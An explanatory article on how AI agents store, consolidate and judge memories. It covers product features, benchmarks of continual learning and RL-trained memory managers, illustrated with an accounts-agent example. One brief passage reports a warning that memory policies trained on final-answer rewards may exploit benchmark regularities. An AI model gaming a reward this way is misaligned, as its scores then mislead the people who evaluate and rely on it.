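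On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, the agent succeeded on 41.1% of tasks, 7 points above the strongest alternative, with a memory one-twelfth the size. The consolidator had trained only on ScienceWorld, but it also did best on household tasks in another text game (60.2%) and on simulated websites (52.3%). This is good evidence that it learned something general about keeping notes. However, all three tests are simulations, and office rules probably have more exceptions.

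Repeated consolidation can also make notes less useful. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites an earlier experiment in which notes became more useful as a model rewrote them, then less useful as the rewriting continued. Access to the original transcripts should help, since the consolidator doesn't have to work from a summary of a summary.

Anthropic announced dreaming for Managed Agents, its service for developers, on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). It was still a research preview in November. A dream reads an existing memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a separate store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced, leaving the original unchanged, according to Anthropic's *Dreams*. The developer can watch the process, read the result, and use or discard it. A firm could compare the two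 stores to check whether Harlow was still in the new one, though developers can also let dreams update the memory automatically.

The evidence that this helps is thin. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates at Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so Harvey's agents must have been finishing no more than about a sixth of those tasks before. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or what else changed.

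OpenAI also uses the word "dreaming" for a process that runs in the background of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, mostly saved things when users asked it to. A year later, OpenAI added a process that reads past chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers. Thurrott dates the latest version to June 2026. The process can change a note about an upcoming trip to say that the trip has happened. The Decoder reports that the score on OpenAI's own test of questions where the date matters rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year. Users see only a summary of what the process wrote, so its output is harder to check than that of Anthropic's dreams.

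### What the products did in late 2026

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude's memory as of November 2026, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT's as of October. For Gemini, the table uses what Google had published by August. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* covers details users ask Gemini to keep. Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's other Google apps, began in January as an optional US beta (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*).

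| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can draw on | Topics saved during chats and tasks; old chats, on paid plans | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps | Saved information, past chats, connected Google apps |
| Default | On for individual plans; off in most older business accounts until each member turns it on | Varies by plan, region and workspace; improved memory is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | Past chats on; Personal Intelligence off until the user opts in |
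| What users can review | Every saved topic, in full | A summary, and sources for some answers | Saved information and past chats |
| Avoiding memory in one chat | Turn it off before the first message, or use an incognito chat | Use an unpersonalised temporary chat | Turn off Personal Intelligence, or use a temporary chat |

Claude used to summarise a user's chats once a day. It now saves short topic files during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says Claude shares these files with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. The sharing works only when Cowork runs in the cloud. Each project has its own memory, which Claude doesn't use in other projects. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion, and it never saves financial account numbers, even if the user asks. An accounts agent would therefore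 need to keep suppliers' bank details somewhere else.

Deleting something from these products can take several steps, although Letta calls forgetting trivial when memory is text. If a user deletes a chat with Claude, the memories that came from it remain until the user deletes them too. In ChatGPT, the user may have to remove the saved memory, the original chat, and any file or connected app with the same information. Choosing "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring it up. Google tells users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that has the information, since Gemini could otherwise find it again in whichever one was left.

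These products mostly remember things about the user, such as projects and preferences. A firm that builds its own agent has more control. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, each memory is a file, and a log records which agent and session it came from. Developers can restore an earlier version, and several agents can share a store with different permissions. The accounts firm could put the courier rule in a store that its agents can read but not change, and let them write what they learn about Harlow in a second store.

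## How does an agent decide whether a stored memory applies?

The note that best matches a task may be the wrong one to follow. In the earlier search, the Harlow exception mattered most but ranked below the general notes on couriers and postage. After the search, the agent still needs context judgement, which means deciding whether a note is still true, applies to this case and should change what the agent does.

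A well-matched note can be wrong in several ways. By July the courier rule from March is out of date, but it still matches a courier bill. The Harlow note also resembles an invoice for Benton, another client on a fixed fee, but Benton's fee doesn't cover delivery. A note to "download bank statements as PDFs, because the spreadsheet export fails" may be based on one afternoon when the bank's website was down. If the agent has kept both the March rule and the June rule that replaced it, their wording is too alike for similarity to distinguish them.

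*MemComposer* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that showing an agent more of the most similar records didn't steadily improve its work. The agents handled simulated customer-service requests, and the best number of records differed between retail, airline and telecom tasks.

### Four gates

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes four gates that a memory has to pass to improve later work. The memory has to survive in storage (preservation), reach the context (access), enter the agent's reasoning (utilization) and make the result better (effect). If Harlow gets a wrong bill in April, the fault could lie at any of these gates.

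| Gate | What went wrong | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Consolidation merged the client notes and dropped the exception | Restore it from the transcript |
| Access | The note ranked third, and the scaffold retrieved only two | Retrieve more notes, or search by client name |
| Utilization | The note was in the context, but the model followed the general courier rule | Put client exceptions next to the rules they change |
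| Effect | The agent followed the note, but Harlow's new contract charges for delivery | Check the contract before billing |

The paper proposes that the least reliable gate limits the final result. For example, suppose storage works 95% of the time, utilization 60%, and the other two gates 90% each, where each figure assumes the earlier gates worked. The memory then helps in about 46% of cases. Perfect storage would raise this only to 49%, while 90% utilization would raise it to 69%.

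Many memory tests measure only whether a note has survived and whether the agent can find it. An agent can correctly answer a tester who asks what the manager said about Harlow, yet still get the next Harlow bill wrong. Using memory well also includes rejecting a note when better evidence contradicts it, so counting how often an agent follows its notes doesn't measure its judgement.

### When a note is worth using

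Suppose a note that applies saves the agent 10 minutes, and one that doesn't apply costs the firm 120 minutes of corrected bills and apologies. If p is the chance that the note applies, using it without a check pays when

10p > 120(1 − p), which means p > 12/13, or about 92%.

So a note that is right nine times out of ten loses 3 minutes per use on average.

Now suppose the agent can open the client's contract, which takes one minute and always shows whether the note is wrong. Checking first saves 10p − 1 minutes on average.

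| Chance that the note applies | Average saving, unchecked | Average saving, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −55 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 80% | −16 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 90% | −3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99.5% | 9.35 minutes | 8.95 minutes |

With this check, a note is worth consulting even if its chance of applying is just above 10%. Skipping the check makes sense only when that chance is above about 99.2%.

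Real checks make mistakes. If a check passes 95% of the notes that apply and 10% of those that don't, the average saving at p = 80% falls from 7 minutes to 4.2, which is still far better than losing 16 minutes without a check. If the check passed more than about 27% of the notes that don't apply, the agent would do better to ignore the note.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, derive an inequality of the same form for the decision to save a new instruction. If a proposed instruction is good with probability π, and a test accepts good ones at rate α and bad ones at rate β, saving what passes helps on average when

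παG > (1 − π)βL

where G is the average gain from a good instruction and L the average loss from a bad one. They also show when a second test is useful. Two tests that each pass 10% of bad instructions will together pass only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they are fooled by the same ones. For the accounts agent, finding a second note that agrees with the first is weak confirmation if a model derived both from the same conversation. The contract is a better check because it has a different origin.

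The hard part in practice is estimating p. The source, date and scope saved with the note all help.

### A good rule on the wrong tasks

Cheng and colleagues also measured what happens when an agent receives a sound instruction on tasks it wasn't meant for. Their agent repairs faulty programs over 12 rounds. The programs fall into nine families, each needing a different kind of repair, such as correcting how a program handles the ends of a range. After each round, a model with fixed weights proposes a short instruction, called a skill. A gate then tests the skill and saves it only if it improves repairs in the current family without worsening them in any family from earlier rounds.

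In eight runs that began with boundary problems, the agent saved one skill from the first round, such as a rule to count values from the low end of a range to the high end inclusive, and rejected everything after that. Using the saved skill on every task raised the score on boundary problems by 0.398, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the scores on four other problem families by between 0.117 and 0.461, with the largest drop in a family called "missing". Averaged over all families and the whole run, the agent scored 0.713, compared with 0.775 for one that never saved anything.

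The researchers then recalculated the average from the same recorded repairs, using those made with the rule for boundary problems and those made without it for every other family. The average rose to 0.816. The rule and the gate's decisions were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from where the agent used the rule. The gate couldn't have prevented the damage, because it had access only to boundary problems when it accepted the rule.

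In 27 further runs with the families in varied orders, agents that kept a separate skill for each family averaged 0.848, compared with 0.785 for agents with one shared skill and 0.793 for agents that saved nothing. The separate memories accumulated 63 skills, and saving one never lowered the next score.

However, the researchers told the agent which family each task belonged to, which removes much of the need for judgement. When a trained classifier picked the family instead, the average fell to 0.810, erasing about 70% of the gain over saving nothing. Choosing skills by word overlap gave 0.822. In a separate test on the final tasks, the agent scored 0.862 with the right family's skill, 0.764 with the original instructions and 0.686 with a skill from the wrong family, so a wrong skill can be worse than none. These averages include tasks for which the memory had no suitable skill, so the differences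 between them don't directly measure the gain or loss from using one note.

Hiding the other skills also helped slightly. When the agent saw all its skills, with family labels and an instruction to apply only the relevant ones, it scored 0.028 lower than when it saw just one. This is weak evidence, because the margin of error around that difference nearly reaches zero.

Limiting where the agent uses each skill also makes it safer to save more skills. With separate memories, a looser gate for saving skills raised the average to 0.884, although 11 of the 287 saved skills lowered the next score. With one shared skill, the same gate lowered the average to 0.744. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not clearly benefit from any of the memory designs. It already scored 0.909 without saved skills and accepted very few.

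An accounts agent could get much of this protection by filing each note under the client or type of bill it came from. But if the agent files the manager's reason for charging couriers to clients only under "couriers", it won't see that reason when it classifies a client's taxi fare.

### Notes that have gone out of date

Sometimes nobody tells the agent that a note is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says he cycles to work every day and, months later, mentions that he has broken his leg. He never says he has stopped cycling, but an assistant planning his commute should realise it. In other cases the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland.

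The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, and tests each with three kinds of prompt. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes the old fact is still true, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan for someone who rides every day. The third is a plain request for help, such as a commute plan for the week. The table shows scores averaged over the two kinds of change.

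| System | Notices the change when asked | Rejects the false assumption | Acts on the change unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

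These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do much better. The test of false assumptions may also be a little harsh, because someone who asks for a maintenance plan could be riding his bicycle again, and he knows this better than the assistant, though a good assistant would still at least mention the leg.

LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but when it did, 56.1% of its answers were still wrong. For questions with a false assumption, 99% were wrong. The errors began when LightMem stored the new information. Its search for related entries found the old fact 60.5% of the time, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

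CUPMem, a system built by Chao and colleagues, checks whether stored memories still apply when new information arrives. It looks for older entries that the information could affect, including entries on other subjects. For example, news of an injury leads it to check entries about travel habits. It then keeps each entry, marks it as stale, replaces it or records that the current state is unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68%, though the same team designed the test, which may have favored the system. CUPMem also acted on changes unprompted less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without it, so marking an entry as stale doesn't guarantee a sensible plan.

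Another approach repairs the agent's draft answer after a memory changes. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) reports that this raised the score on STALE from 0.686 to 0.736 but did not help on a harder set of cases.

Dates can mislead an agent as well as help it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave models a calendar entry that put a meeting in Room B and an old note that put it in Room A. The three larger models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, almost never followed the note when it looked plainly old. But when the researchers made the note look newer than the calendar entry and otherwise more credible, the 8-billion-parameter model followed it every time. Making the note just one day newer was enough to sharply increase how often models followed it. The larger models read the dates correctly but gave them too much weight.

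If the scaffold rewrites the March courier rule during consolidation in July and stamps it with July's date, the old rule will look newer than the June rule that replaced it. The note should keep the date the manager gave the instruction, and the scaffold can store the rewrite date separately. Hu and Ramachandran found that adding such details helped all four models they tested, and that settling the conflict before the model saw it brought accuracy close to 100%. Their models were small and read fixed text instead of calling a live calendar, so the exact rates may not carry over to leading agents.

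### Training an agent to manage its memory

Instead of writing rules for all this, developers can train a model to manage memory by reinforcement learning. The model tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *Memory-R1* to use Mem0's four operations for editing a memory store. In one of their examples, a user adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained model treated the second adoption as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy. The trained model updated the entry to include both dogs.

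Nobody has to label the correct operation. The model tries an operation, a second model answers a question from the resulting memory, and the reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. One version of the training compares several attempts at the same step. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets a score of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the successful attempt. The researchers used a similar method to train the answering model to pick out the useful entries from the 60 retrieved.

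Trained on only 152 questions, the system scored 62.7 on a test about long conversations, as judged by another model, while Mem0 scored 45.7. A version that only imitated examples from GPT-5 scored 58.8, so most of the gain came from some training for the task, and reinforcement learning added about 4 points.

Later systems leave more decisions to the model. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgeMem, which also learns when to retrieve and summarise. It learned to summarise its results before the context was full. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trains a model to use ordinary files as its memory, but only within a single task.

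In MemComposer, a search fetches ten records of past tasks, and a trained model called the composer reads them with the new request and chooses which to show the agent and in what order. The composer's reward depends mainly on whether the agent then completes the task. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the average success rate was 33.5% without memory, 44.4% with the most similar records and 50.8% with the composer's choice.

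The composer learned to choose records that ranked lower for similarity, and the share that came from successful tasks fell from 45.5% to 35.6%. One record, of an agent that had miscalculated a price difference, still showed how to carry out an exchange. Providing that record raised the number of successes from zero to four in four attempts.

### Does the judgement transfer?

Memory-R1 also improved results on two other sets of conversations without further training, but all three tests involve remembering dialogue, so this is transfer between similar tasks. *Memory Type Varies* (2026) reports that Mem-α, another trained system, handles sequences about ten times longer than those it was trained on, though handling longer material is a different challenge from handling a new kind of task.

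In a more demanding test, Xie and colleagues trained a composer only on retail tasks, then used it for airline and telecom tasks with records from those fields. The agent succeeded on 53.8% of airline attempts and 38.8% of telecom attempts with this composer, compared with 52.5% and 40.0% with composers trained in those fields, and 32.5% and 22.5% without memory. The retail-trained composer was practically as good as the others, since the results differed by one attempt in 80 for airline tasks and two in 160 for telecom tasks.

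This is good evidence that some of the skill is general. The three fields have different tools and policies, but all three involve customer service with a simulated user. The composer worked with records of whole tasks, and Xie and colleagues didn't test it on separate facts and rules like the Harlow exception. Their agents had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a leading model might choose well enough without a composer.

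*Learning How to Remember* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) suggests moving the memory manager to a new field even when none of its memories are useful there. It reports better transfer between tasks in text games and simulated environments. An accounts agent could also benefit from a general habit of looking for exceptions, but it would still need to know that a fixed-fee contract can override a billing rule.

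The weight that training gives to each kind of mistake may transfer worst. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) warns that rewards based only on final answers don't directly require a memory to be faithful or traceable, and that trained policies may exploit regularities in a benchmark. Such rewards also usually count every failure equally. If a note that applies raises the chance of success by as much as a wrong one lowers it, training will favour using any note that is more likely than not to apply. The firm in the earlier example needs a note to be 92% likely to apply. To train an agent for that firm, a developer would have to include the 120 minutes in the reward and estimate a similar figure for every other kind of mistake the agent could make.

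## Do agents with memory get better with experience?

Agents with memory can improve with experience even when the model's weights are frozen, though how much varies widely with the kind of work. Several tests from 2026 show this by comparing an experienced agent with a fresh copy of the same model. Most older tests of agent memory didn't make this comparison, which is needed because an agent could keep its notes safe, find the right one and judge correctly that it applies, yet still do the task no better than the fresh copy.

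### Remembering and improving

LongMemEval, a common memory test, measures how well a system answers questions about facts from a long history of conversations. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.6% on it with the whole history in its context, 65.6% with the paper's own memory system and 59.4% with Mem0. But an agent that can recall a fact may still fail to act on it, as in the earlier Harlow example.

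In a pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the correct fact in their context but failed to act on it between 45% and 53% of the time, depending on the memory system. A recall test would not have revealed these failures, because the agents already had the fact. The pilot used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, so current models may do much better.

MemoryAgentBench, released in 2025, gives an agent a long text in pieces and tests whether the agent can retrieve facts, learn a new task from examples, understand the text as a whole and replace facts that later passages contradict. Learning a task from examples is close to learning on the job, but the text is fixed in advance, so the agent never sees the results of its own actions. A high score may also be due as much to a strong model as to a good memory.

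### Gain

Suppose the accounts agent files 80% of bills correctly in March and 90% in April. April's bills may just have been easier. If a fresh copy without notes would have filed 92% of April's bills correctly, the agent's memory made it slightly worse. An agent can also learn a lot while its scores stay flat because the work is getting harder.

A tester can separate these effects by running the agent twice on the same tasks. In the stateful run, the agent carries its experience from one task to the next. In the stateless run, the tester resets it before every task. The difference between the two scores is the gain. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide this by the room for improvement, or headroom, so that they can average across tasks with different scales:

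normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If a fresh agent files 60% of bills correctly and an experienced one files 70%, the normalized gain is 10/40, or 25%. An agent that improves from 92% to 94% also gets 25%, although it files only two more bills in every hundred correctly. An agent that goes from 20% to 50% gets 37.5%, but a firm would prefer the one that files 94% correctly. Comparing agents therefore requires both the gain and the stateful score, which is the experienced agent's accuracy.

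### Continual Learning Bench

Researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Snorkel AI, a data company, designed Continual Learning Bench to measure gain. It has 301 problems in six sequences:

| Task | Problems | What an agent can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied frequencies accurately |
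| Poker | 120 hands | How three fixed opponents play | Winning chips |
| Database questions | 40 questions | The layout and formats of the data | Correct answers after few queries |
| Patient survival | 20 reports | How traits recorded in different studies relate to survival | Beating a forecast based on the current study's average |
| Bug fixing | 19 bugs | Where code and tests are in two projects | Working fixes in few steps |
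| Furniture sales | 12 forecasts | Growth rates and price effects across three stores | Accurate five-year forecasts |

A task has to meet three conditions to be included. It must leave room for a model to improve beyond what its general training provides, its problems must share some hidden structure, and an agent must be able to learn something from earlier problems that helps with later ones. A chain of questions from an ordinary benchmark wouldn't qualify, because a strong model could answer each one without learning from the rest. Two of the researchers checked every task, and then two or three experts in the field judged whether it was realistic and whether an agent with memory should improve at it.

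In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The database has obscure column names and inconsistent formats, such as electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns 1 − (queries/15), or 0.8 after three queries and 0.2 after twelve, and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that remembers that electronics prices are in cents can save a query or two on each later question that involves electronics.

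After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a column with updated electronics prices but leave the old one, split a date column in two, and replace one table while keeping an incomplete copy of the original. An agent that trusts its old notes can get plausible but wrong answers, as the accounts agent would if it kept charging clients for couriers after June. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

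The evaluation covered twelve systems built on five models. "Full context" keeps the whole history in the context window. The notepad systems let the model write its own notes, Mem0 retrieves short facts, and ACE keeps a playbook of advice. Claude Code and Codex use their own compaction. Every system except Codex ran five times on each task, usually with the problems in different orders.

The table gives the paper's results and the revised results that Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard showed on 25 November 2026. The reward column gives the stateful score relative to a fixed baseline, the score of a stateless GPT-5.4. All figures except cost are percentages, and the margins are 95% intervals.

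| System | Gain, paper | Reward, paper | Gain, November | Reward, November | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | 24.1 | 19.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | 24.1 | 18.5 | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | 22.4 | 14.8 | $18 |
| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Full context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 18.3 | $50 |
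| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 13.2 | $32 |
| Full context, Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | 15.5 | 9.2 | $8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 (one run) | 14.6 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 5.7 | $27 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | 8.1 | 0.3 | $13 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 6.6 | $63 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | 15.6 | 10.4 | $14 |
| Full context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | 3.6 | −7.6 | $15 |

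The best system captured about a quarter of its headroom, but no agent could capture all of it. Full marks on the database task would require answering 40 questions correctly without running any queries, including the first question, when the agent has never seen the database. Snorkel AI was still working on human scores for some of the tasks in November, so we don't know how much a good learner could capture.

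The results behind the average also vary widely by task. When the formula is applied to the paper's totals for each task, Sonnet 4.6 with full context captured 71% of its headroom on furniture sales, between 23% and 25% on databases, radio monitoring and bug fixing, 7% on patient survival, and only 3% on poker. The sales task lets agents keep files between forecasts, including code and trained statistical models, so even the "full context" systems had some external memory there.

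### Stability and plasticity

Each task has stretches where conditions stay roughly the same, such as the 20 questions before the database changes. Asawa and colleagues divide normalized gain into two parts. Stability is the gain from the first problem of each stretch, when the agent has only older experience. Plasticity is the gain from the remaining problems, when the agent has had some feedback under the new conditions.

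Each part counts in proportion to its number of problems. If B is the set of first problems, f is the fraction of all problems that belong to B, and the bars are averages, then

stability = f × (stateful_B − stateless_B) / (maximum − stateless)

with all scores averaged over the relevant problems, and plasticity uses the same formula for the remaining ones. The two parts add up to the normalized gain.

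This makes stability look small when stretches are long. Only two of the 40 database questions begin a new stretch, and on the first one the agent has no experience to use. Suppose an agent's lead over its stateless self is 0 on question 1, 0.6 on question 21 and 0.3 on every other question, and the stateless average is 0.2. Plasticity is then 0.95 × 0.3/0.8, or about 36%, while stability is 0.05 × 0.3/0.8, or about 2%, even though the agent's lead right after the migration, on question 21, was twice its usual size. It is therefore safer to compare the stability of different systems than to compare a system's stability with its plasticity.

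In that comparison, the Sonnet 4.6 notepad was the most stable but adapted less to new information. Full context and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came after they saw feedback in the new stretch.

Two transcripts show what goes wrong. In the sales task, an agent learned that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. After the next round of feedback, it decided this was too low and forecast 321 rising to 580, letting one year's result override everything it had seen before. In the survival task, an agent had notes from earlier studies about traits that the current study didn't measure. It decided that those traits belonged to "a different study schema" and gave the same three survival figures for 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent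 failed at the utilization gate because it didn't use the notes it had.

### Is plain context really better?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), repeats this as a general finding and warns that memory can eventually do more harm than good if nobody controls what goes into it. The survey cites an experiment in which repeatedly consolidated notes ended up being worse than having no memory.

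Full context with Sonnet 4.6 came first, and ACE did badly for its price. But a fair test of memory systems should hold the model fixed, and Mem0 was tested only with GPT-5.4. On that model, Mem0 gained 20.2% and full context gained 20.1%. The intervals were wide and overlapping, so neither was meaningfully better.

Full context and Mem0 had almost the same average but did well on different tasks. By the same calculation from the paper's totals, full context captured more of the headroom on radio monitoring (38% vs. 20%) and sales (57% vs. 42%), while Mem0 captured more on databases (36% vs. 24%) and bug fixing (27% vs. 7%). One plausible reason is that a database fact or the location of a test file fits in a short note, while tracking channels or forecasting sales depends on many observations taken together. Six tasks are too few to establish this, and the bug-fixing results varied a lot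 between runs.

A single task can also shift the averages a lot. The GPT-5.4 notepad gained only 7.8% overall because its experience made it much worse at the survival task, where its normalized gain was −48%. Its average over the other five tasks was 19%, close to the averages of the other two systems.

By November, Mem0 had a gain of 22.4% and full context with GPT-5.4 had 18.9%, but full context still had the higher reward. Snorkel AI defines gain relative to the same system's stateless run, so the baseline can differ between systems. In the paper, the stateless score on the database task was 4.33 for Mem0, 5.53 for full context with GPT-5.4 and 8.20 for Claude Code. On the radio task, reward minus gain is 19.76 for all twelve systems on the leaderboard, and the paper has the same figure. The systems probably tie there because an agent without memory can report only the signals in the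 current scan. Reward is measured against a common baseline, which is why full context with GPT-5.4 has identical reward and gain.

Mem0 can lead on gain but trail on reward because its stateless scores are lower than full context's on five of the six tasks. The two systems use the same model, so this difference must come from the scaffold or from chance. Chance is plausible because each system had only one stateless run per task. The intervals account for variation between the stateful runs but not for uncertainty in the stateless score, so they are probably too narrow.

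The results support a more modest claim, that none of these memory systems reliably beat keeping the whole history on sequences of 12 to 120 problems. A firm's accounts would outgrow the context window within months, and the firm would then need some form of external memory, even if full context had worked well until then. The five models tested had also all come out by April 2026. The November leaderboard had no newer ones, and nobody had yet submitted a system that updates its weights.

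### Learning from corrections

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, report a much larger improvement. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. Their agents handled 97 banking requests from a simulated customer. To succeed, an agent had to find the right rules among about 700 policy documents and leave the bank's records exactly as they should be.

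Each agent went through all 97 requests four times, starting a new conversation for each attempt. The control agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. The other two agents could also search a Spark store that started empty. After each attempt, one of these two learned only whether it had succeeded. The other also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, and a comparison with its own actions. The agent then wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

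| Model | Feedback | Average success rate | Requests solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

With corrections, Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 17.0%, 2.6 times its rate without memory. The multiple is large partly because the starting rate was so low. Sonnet 5's success rate rose by a smaller multiple but by more percentage points. Mistral Large gained about 11% of the possible improvement from its starting rate to 100%, and Sonnet 5 gained about 20%.

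The improvement came from memory. On the first attempt, Mistral Large solved 6 requests without memory and 9 with corrections, a difference that could be due to chance. By the fourth attempt, the agent with corrections solved 23, while the agent without memory had not improved. That agent had access to every policy document, so memory added something beyond ordinary document search.

The agent could have improved simply because it had been given the answers to the requests it was retested on. Tablan and colleagues reply that the customer's wording varied each time, so the agent had to recognise the situation before it could apply a rule. They also found that the rules helped a different model. Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% using the rules that Mistral Large had written, and Mistral Large rose from 6.4% to 28.9% using Sonnet 5's. These results show that the rules can transfer between models,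 but they don't fully answer the objection, because the second model faced the same 97 requests and stored answers would have helped it too.

Their own results suggest that lessons from one request did little to help with others. When an agent first saw the later requests, its store already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet its first-attempt success was no better than the control's. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, where each request tends to depend on its own rule. For the accounts firm, the study is good evidence that an agent can stop repeating a mistake after being corrected, but weak evidence that a correction about Harlow would help with Benton.

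The study is also limited because the feedback was always correct and always arrived, which wouldn't be true of feedback from a busy finance manager. Each condition ran only once, and nobody tested the version with success-or-failure feedback on Sonnet 5. The study also didn't include an agent that kept its earlier conversations in context, so we can't tell whether Spark works better than doing that.

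This last gap explains most of the apparent conflict with Continual Learning Bench. Tablan and colleagues found a gain when they compared memory with no memory. Asawa and colleagues also found a gain for Mem0 over its own stateless run, but not over full context. The tasks differed too. The banking agents got the same request again after seeing the right actions, while agents in Continual Learning Bench faced new problems and had to work out the common structure from test failures or scores, and in the survival task they got no scores.

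An older system gives some evidence that experience transfers between tasks. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an agent with fixed weights that kept notes while playing ScienceWorld. The notes raised its first-attempt scores by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks, and its scores rose further as it updated the notes.

Corrections also help much more when they explain the answer. In *AhaBench*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models one example of a calculation and then gave them new numbers. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after seeing the example's answer, an explanation and working code, but only 6% after seeing the answer alone. GPT-5.4 scored 78% and 34%. Adapting working code is easier than finding a method, so the higher scores mostly measure how well the models reuse a procedure. But a finance manager gives an agent similar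 help when she explains why Harlow is different, which probably takes her one more sentence.

The same researchers tested experience without such help, using mystery stories that a model had to solve by asking up to 20 questions. They compared its score on a new story with and without the records of six earlier ones. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 12.6 points out of 100. Three other models gained between 2.8 and 5.9 points and one lost 3.8, but these four changes were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

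### Results for newer models

A high score on a long sequence of work isn't necessarily evidence of learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42% of levels with one submission each and 48% when it could revise a failed submission after feedback. It completed all five levels in 23% of tasks. The paper notes that isolating the effect of knowledge carried between tasks would require a comparison run in which the agent carries nothing over, and it didn't include one.

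The falling pass rate over the five levels doesn't show a failure to learn either. An agent with a steady 75% chance of passing each level would complete all five only 24% of the time, almost exactly Opus 5's rate.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared stateful and stateless agents using newer models. The agents had 30 minutes to build a machine-learning model for each problem, then moved on to a related one, such as forecasting for a different part of an electricity network. The stateful agents kept their conversation and files between problems, while the stateless ones started again each time.

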